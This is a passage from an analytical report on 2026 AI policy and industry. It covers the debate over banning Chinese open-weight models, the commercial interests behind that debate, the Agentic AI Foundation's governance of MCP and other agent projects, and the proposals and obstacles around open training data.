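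That advantage exists because attackers do not have Mythos. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws before anyone had fixed them. Zemlin came close to admitting this in his slides. He listed "Frontier AI — directly or via open-weight" among the attackers' resources, and noted that an attacker needs one working exploit, while defenders must check every finding and repair it correctly. He thought the attackers were winning for now. These are reasons to doubt the foundation's argument, made two months later, that equal access favours defenders.

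The two positions can be reconciled. Attackers can also access closed models "directly", according to the slide, so a ban on open weights would not leave them without AI tools. Zemlin also listed open models among the defenders' tools. He could consistently hold that labs should withhold a dangerous model while defenders patch their software, and that open models of similar ability should follow later. But neither the letter nor the foundation's post proposes such a delay.

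The head start may have been short in any case. The House committees wrote that in September an American lab found an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyber exploits. That was five months after Mythos appeared, in line with the lag the AI Security Institute had measured. Defenders who needed more than five months to install patches lost the benefit.

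### Who stood to gain

Forlini did not believe anyone in the debate was arguing from principle alone. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, openly acknowledged his company's interest, saying that with more use, "you'll have to sell a lot more NVIDIA computers". The large closed labs are trying to reduce their dependence on NVIDIA's chips, so companies that run open models may become more important customers. Replit, which builds its coding service on other companies' models, told Forlini it would welcome pressure on prices. The delivery company DoorDash, another signatory, was one of three companies the House committees approached about their use of Chinese models.

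OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, because Chinese models compete with its products. Forlini suggested that OpenAI feared government control over which models companies may offer. OpenAI had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

Anthropic sells closed models and would gain customers if cheaper Chinese ones disappeared, as Amodei recognised. Fortune (2026) reported in August that David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, had accused him of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily meet. The charge only partly fits the testing plan, because Amodei approved of exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. But an anonymous source had told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source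 models. The source did not say which labs, and Amodei's denial covers only Anthropic.

The Linux Foundation's interest is less direct. Many signatories pay it membership fees, but Anthropic is also a leading member of its Agentic AI Foundation.

### What Washington decided

By early December 2026 the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models. In August the White House completed a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. Axios (2026) reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models that are already public.

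The letter's contribution is hard to judge. Kratsios had defended open models before it appeared, and officials had already blocked similar bans in 2025. The administration also had diplomatic reasons for leaving Chinese companies off the blacklist.

The United States added an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore to the Entity List on 24 November for suspected diversion of AI chips, not for reasons related to models, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Alibaba denied that the subsidiary had diverted chips. New rules that month restricted remote access to American chips. Both measures are closer to what Amodei had asked for than to a ban on weights.

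Congress has focused on what the government buys. Zhou described two proposals that were not yet law in mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would apply a similar rule to the Defense Department and extend it to "derivative models", including those made by fine-tuning or distilling a listed model. An American company could then lose a government contract because of the model its product is built on, even if it ran that model entirely on its own machines.

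The House committees' November report went further in its warnings. The chairmen compared Chinese models to Huawei equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. They argued that models would be harder to trace. But their first recommendation was to build an American alternative, and their second was to find out which models are in use. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

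## Neutral governance, the Agentic AI Foundation and open data

OpenAI and Microsoft signed the July 2026 letter on open weights and Anthropic did not, but all three had helped found the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) seven months earlier. AI agents are programs that let a model carry out tasks with other software. Each founder decided whether to publish its own models, but they all agreed to share some of the code that connects models to other software.

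### Why rivals want a neutral owner

Zemlin expects competitors to build on the same infrastructure if none of them controls it. A company that relies on a rival's protocol has to worry that the rival will abandon it or change it to favour its own products. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF* says that effective control by one organisation is fine for a product but "a liability for infrastructure", even if the software is technically open. Neutral governance means that a body no single company controls owns the project's name, and written rules set out who makes decisions.

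One of Zemlin's two precedents is Kubernetes, which Google released in 2014 as a challenger to Amazon, the market leader in cloud computing. Customers who set up their software for Kubernetes could move it between clouds more easily, which suited Google as a smaller supplier. Google gave the project to a new Linux Foundation body in 2015, and Amazon later sold a Kubernetes service of its own.

Meta created PyTorch and handed it over to the Linux Foundation in 2022. In his May 2026 slides, Zemlin listed eight companies whose chips work with it, including NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Huawei. He called neutrality "exactly why every accelerator has a path through it". This probably overstates the effect of neutrality, since PyTorch already ran on Google's and AMD's chips under Meta. Neutral ownership may have made chip makers more willing to keep investing, but this is harder to show. Kubernetes is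 the better precedent, because most of its growth came after Google gave it away.

### From caution to the AAIF

In September 2025 Zemlin warned against imposing structure on AI agents too early. Three months later the Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). The launch can be reconciled with his warning because the AAIF began by taking over three projects that developers were already using (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025) rather than by designing standards.

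The most important was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic had released in November 2024. The owner of a tool, such as a customer database, runs an MCP server that lists what the tool can do. An AI assistant reads the list, sends a request in a standard format and receives the result. Without a common protocol, connecting five assistants to 20 tools could take 100 separate connectors. With MCP, each assistant and each tool needs only one implementation, or 25 in total.

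OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a convention for giving coding agents project-specific instructions in a plain text file. More than 60,000 open-source projects had adopted it in the four months since its release. Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, contributed goose, an agent that runs on the user's own computer.

By May 2026 Zemlin sounded less cautious. He told his audience that standards for agents' identity, payments and provenance would take shape within 12 months, and that companies should "be in the room or live with what gets written without you". By February the AAIF had set up seven working groups on subjects such as identity, security and commerce. His earlier warning seems to apply to some of these subjects, where practice was less settled than it was for MCP.

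To explain the AAIF's purpose, its executive director, Gilbert, argued in the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* that "fragmented, proprietary approaches don't scale". In October, when the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it had passed 300 members, he also said the members wanted to know how agents prove their identity, how others can verify what an agent did, and who is accountable for it.

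Identifying agents is already a practical problem. Nalley (2026) explained in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that developers traditionally register an application with a service in advance, so the service knows what is connecting to it. MCP lets programs connect without prior contact, and attackers can exploit this to trick users into granting access. Better technical standards can reduce that risk. They can also record which agent acted and on whose instructions, but contracts and courts will decide who pays for the damage.

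### How a project changes hands

A developer who wants to give a project to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) applies through a public form. The AAIF's Technical Committee considers how widely people use the project, how healthy its contributor community is, and whether it has a realistic plan for the next six to 12 months. Under the rules on the AAIF's project proposals page, more than half of all committee members must vote in favour, which currently means five of eight. The governing board then gives final approval. A rejected project can apply again after three months if it has made progress.

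For the legal transfer, LF Energy, the Linux Foundation's group for energy software, asks a project to approve a technical charter, agree to transfer its trademarks and pass a licence scan. According to the Linux Foundation's *Community Project*, the foundation also takes ownership of domain names and online accounts. Contributors keep the copyright in their code and license it to the project.

The trademark matters most, because anyone can already copy open-source code. Anthropic could still develop a private version from MCP's code, but it could not call the result MCP, and it cannot withdraw the versions it has published.

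MCP has its own legal entity within the foundation, and its code and specification use the Apache 2.0 licence. The AAIF's board decides on budgets, investments, recruitment and new projects, but each project makes its own technical decisions. When MCP joined, the Model Context Protocol (2025) team wrote that "little changes" for it.

This was accurate, and it is also the arrangement's main weakness. Under the Model Context Protocol's governance rules, each maintainer looks after one part of the project. Above them, core maintainers meet every two weeks to vote on proposals. Lead maintainers can veto any decision and can appoint or remove core maintainers. Individuals hold their positions even if they change employers, and no company has a reserved seat.

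The two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both work for Anthropic. The Model Context Protocol (2026) team promoted Delimarsky to that role in April 2026, four months after the transfer, and made Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services a core maintainer at the same time. Nick Cooper of OpenAI is also a core maintainer. Anthropic's competitors therefore take part in the votes, but the two Anthropic employees hold a veto. The other maintainers cannot remove that veto, because only lead maintainers may propose changes to the governance rules. Any such change also needs the support of two-thirds of the core maintainers and the foundation's approval.

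Founders of open source projects often have this much power, as Linus Torvalds does over Linux. But Torvalds works for the Linux Foundation, so none of the companies that compete over Linux pays his salary.

The risk that others could leave restrains the lead maintainers. Google and Microsoft could copy the code and continue under another name if the maintainers openly favoured Claude. But doing so would split a standard with more than 10,000 servers, so rivals would probably tolerate a good deal of minor favouritism first.

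### Members, money and votes

The AAIF had 305 members in October 2026. They include JPMorgan Chase, Huawei, the Gates Foundation and NIST. The Agentic AI Foundation's membership page gives these terms:

| Level | Dues for a company already in the Linux Foundation | Part in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum, at most eight members | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
| Gold | $200,000 | A shared board seat, filled by election |
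| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | Can join working groups and nominate people for committees |
| Associate, for approved non-profits, universities and public bodies | Free | Can propose working groups, but has no vote |

Critics of such foundations object that large companies buy influence. *Agentic AI Foundation* (Willison, 2025), a software developer's blog post from launch day, listed the Platinum price next to the "heavyweight" founders. Those founders (Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) still hold all eight places, so a ninth company could not buy a guaranteed seat.

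The AAIF does not distribute votes by dues alone. Its announcements of December 2025, February 2026 and October 2026 name 43 Gold members. At $200,000 each, they would pay $8.6 million, about three times the $2.8 million from the Platinum members. In January the Gold members received one representative on the board, Zhong Wu of Shopify.

Each Platinum member also appoints one person to the Technical Committee, so the same eight companies dominate both stages of admitting a project. David Nalley of Amazon Web Services chaired the board in early 2026, and the Agentic AI Foundation lists a chair from Anthropic and a co-chair from Microsoft for the committee.

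The AAIF's board does not control technical decisions within projects. Anyone can watch the Technical Committee's meetings, and applicants do not have to be members. Two of the four new projects that the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced in October came from Platinum members. Anthropic contributed Agent Skills, a format for packaging instructions that agents can load when they need them, and OpenAI contributed Open Responses, a common format for sending requests to models. The other two projects came from outside that group. Hugging Face contributed OpenEnv, which provides practice environments for training agents, and Alibaba contributed OpenSandbox, which runs agents in isolation from other systems.

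The AAIF now hosts ten projects, having added Google's Agent2Agent protocol and two tools for routing agents' traffic. Manik Surtani, its chief technology officer, said the foundation gives the community a place to build "with no single company controlling the outcome". That is fair, but eight companies could still agree with one another. For example, a tool that let customers take their agents' accumulated memory to a new supplier would help users but might suit none of the labs on the committee.

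The AAIF has kept rivals among its participants. Alibaba made its contribution a month before the United States blacklisted one of its subsidiaries. Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, joined in the same quarter as NIST, which had tested DeepSeek's models and found them easy to misuse.

### Which kinds of concentration it can reduce

Neutral governance works best at preventing one company from controlling the connections between products. A company that has built an MCP server for its customer database and uses it with Claude can switch to Gemini, or to an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, without rebuilding the server. That removes one of the switching costs missing from Nagle and Yue's estimate, though not the cost of rewriting prompts. Open Responses could reduce switching costs further. It is based on OpenAI's interface, so OpenAI presumably had the least to change.

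The best early evidence of cooperation is MCP Apps, an extension launched on 26 January 2026 that lets a tool show an interactive form or chart inside a chat. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, and ChatGPT, Claude, goose and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code all supported it. Nalley said that MCP's move to neutral governance made the collaboration possible. But the launch came less than seven weeks after the move, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all adopted MCP while Anthropic still owned it. By then developers were downloading MCP's software kits 97 million times a month. Rivals were evidently willing to use a competitor's protocol, so neutral ownership may matter more for whether they help to develop it and keep relying on it for years.

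Open protocols do little to reduce concentration among model developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can support MCP fully and keep the weights of their best models private, and a closed model becomes more valuable when it can use thousands of tools. Open-weight models get the same access, which helps them compete, but the protocol doesn't provide the means to train them.

Kubernetes similarly made applications easier to move between cloud providers, yet Amazon, Microsoft and Google are still the largest cloud companies because their customers need expensive data centres, which open-source software cannot provide. In the May slides, Zemlin repeated his prediction that lasting value in AI will go to those who build applications. His examples from the internet era include Google and Amazon, which built on open software and became more powerful than most of the infrastructure companies before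 them.

### Data, the layer still closed

In his keynote, Zemlin also divided AI into six layers and marked five of them open: infrastructure, training, inference, models and agents. Only the data layer was closed, and he called it the most important. His map leaves out hardware, including chips, which are probably more concentrated than any layer on it.

The "open" label for models is also generous, since the strongest ones are closed. Zemlin came close to conceding this when he wrote that "open weights without open data is half a movement". His call for open data goes further than the Open Source Initiative's definition, and only the highest class of the Linux Foundation's own Model Openness Framework requires it.

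He also wrote that "data is the moat", which seems to conflict with his February 2025 argument that distillation leaves labs without a moat. Distillation can pass on much of what a model learned from private data without revealing the data, and according to the same slides, open models caught up within three to six months. If data were a strong moat, they should have taken longer. It is more plausible that labs may need private data to get ahead, while followers can learn from the leaders' outputs. In that case, Anthropic's new defences against distillation would make open data more important.

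Zemlin described three "walls" around training data. The first is copyright, for which he cited the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, Getty's lawsuit against Stability AI, the EU's rules on disclosing training data, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. The settlement resolved claims over pirated books and did not give Anthropic a licence to train on them, so it is a poor guide to what data costs.

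The second is technical. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Reddit, X and Quora charge for access to their data, and some publishers have restricted the Internet Archive. Zemlin thought Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers train on, was getting worse as a result. Cloudflare is a Platinum member of the AAIF. Its customers also have a reasonable case for blocking crawlers, because a website earns nothing when a chatbot answers from its pages.

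The third is national. The EU wants control over European data, the United States and China are separating their AI industries, and India, Japan and South Korea are building their own systems. A dataset that developers can use freely in one country may be unavailable in another.

The first two barriers favour rich companies. OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp $250 million over five years and Axel Springer about $39 million over three, by Zemlin's figures, and Reddit's deals with Google and OpenAI came to more than $200 million. A university or a start-up that gives its model away has no revenue to cover such fees.

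### A consortium to buy data

Zemlin proposed an international consortium that would buy data once, so that each lab would not have to buy it separately. He took the idea from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who wants something like CERN, the physics laboratory funded by many countries. Zemlin estimated that licensing everything from the major publishers would cost $1 billion to $3 billion, and noted that five publishers control more than 60 per cent of English-language books. "If we spend $470B on the metal," he wrote, "we can spend $5B on the substance." The same slide puts American spending on data centres at $700 billion, and he did not explain the difference. On either figure, the data would cost about 1 per cent as much as the hardware, and he concluded that this was a money problem.

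The estimate looks low if the data is to be open. A publisher that licenses its archive to one lab can license it again to others. If three labs each paid what OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, News Corp would earn $750 million in five years. It would want compensation for all three sales if anyone could download the archive for free. At that price, four such publishers would already cost the consortium $3 billion. The consortium could pay less by giving only its members access, but then the data would not be open, and the smaller developers who most need it might be excluded.

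On another slide, Zemlin called coordination the bottleneck, because nearly every company owns some data. His foundation is better suited to that problem and has two relevant projects. One is the Community Data License Agreement, a standard licence for sharing data. Its permissive second version specifically addresses model training, so developers do not have to guess whether a licence written for software or articles allows it. As with OpenMDW, the licence only helps if the owner is willing to share.

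Through the Overture Maps Foundation, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the map company TomTom pool map data in open datasets, which Zemlin called "the template" for sharing between competitors. They have reason to share because each needs an accurate base map, but most earn their money from something else, and TomTom can sell services on top of the shared map. The template should therefore work for other data that companies need but do not sell, such as records of equipment failures. It fits newspapers and books badly because their publishers sell the text.

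OpenEnv, which joined the AAIF five months after the keynote, deals with a different kind of training material, the environments that developers use for reinforcement learning. One example is a copy of a website where an agent attempts tasks. Developers can build these environments themselves without buying a publisher's archive. Ben Burtenshaw of Hugging Face called them a fundamental part of a "fully open stack". They do not replace text, since a model still needs broad training on text before reinforcement learning helps much.

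### The case from digital sovereignty

In his slides, Zemlin presents governments that want their own AI systems as an obstacle to sharing data. The foundation's European branch treats their aim, digital sovereignty, as a reason to take part in open source. Sovereignty here means that a country or organisation can control the technology it depends on. In *Navigating AI and Digital Sovereignty Through Open Governance* (2 December 2026), Boehm argued that sovereignty requires both an open licence and the ability to "influence, safeguard, and adapt" the software, and that organisations gain influence by joining the groups that run it.

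His evidence comes from the foundation's annual report on open source in Europe, which surveyed 367 organisations. Europeans write almost 40 per cent of the changes to critical infrastructure projects such as Kubernetes and OpenStack, yet 31 per cent of the organisations had no formal policy governing their use of open source. Those with advanced governance reported benefits of 4.6 times their costs, compared with 3.6 times for those with none. This modest difference may partly reflect the size or experience of the organisations with advanced governance.

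Boehm's figures on private forks are more persuasive. A fork is a separate copy of a project that an organisation changes for its own use, and 48 per cent of the organisations maintained at least one. Every time the original project releases a new version, they have to reapply their changes. This typically takes 311 hours, or about eight weeks of one person's work, and heavy users of forks spend close to 3,000 hours. Contributing the changes to the original project avoids most of that work, because its maintainers then include them in each new version.

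By Boehm's standard, Europe's position in the AAIF is weak. All eight Platinum members are American. SAP, Ericsson and Adyen are Gold members and share their elected seat with dozens of others. European engineers can still become maintainers of MCP on merit, which may give them more practical influence than a board seat would.

American law also limits how neutral an American foundation can be. In October 2024 Linux's developers removed several Russians from the list of maintainers to comply with sanctions. The Russians could still download and change the code, but they lost the formal role in governance that Boehm considers essential to sovereignty.

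His advice is hardest to follow with models. A European company that fine-tunes an open-weight model from Alibaba or DeepSeek has in effect made a private fork. When the developer releases a better version, the company has to repeat its fine-tuning and testing. It cannot avoid that work by contributing its changes, as it could with Kubernetes or MCP, because most open-weight models have no maintainers who accept outside contributions.
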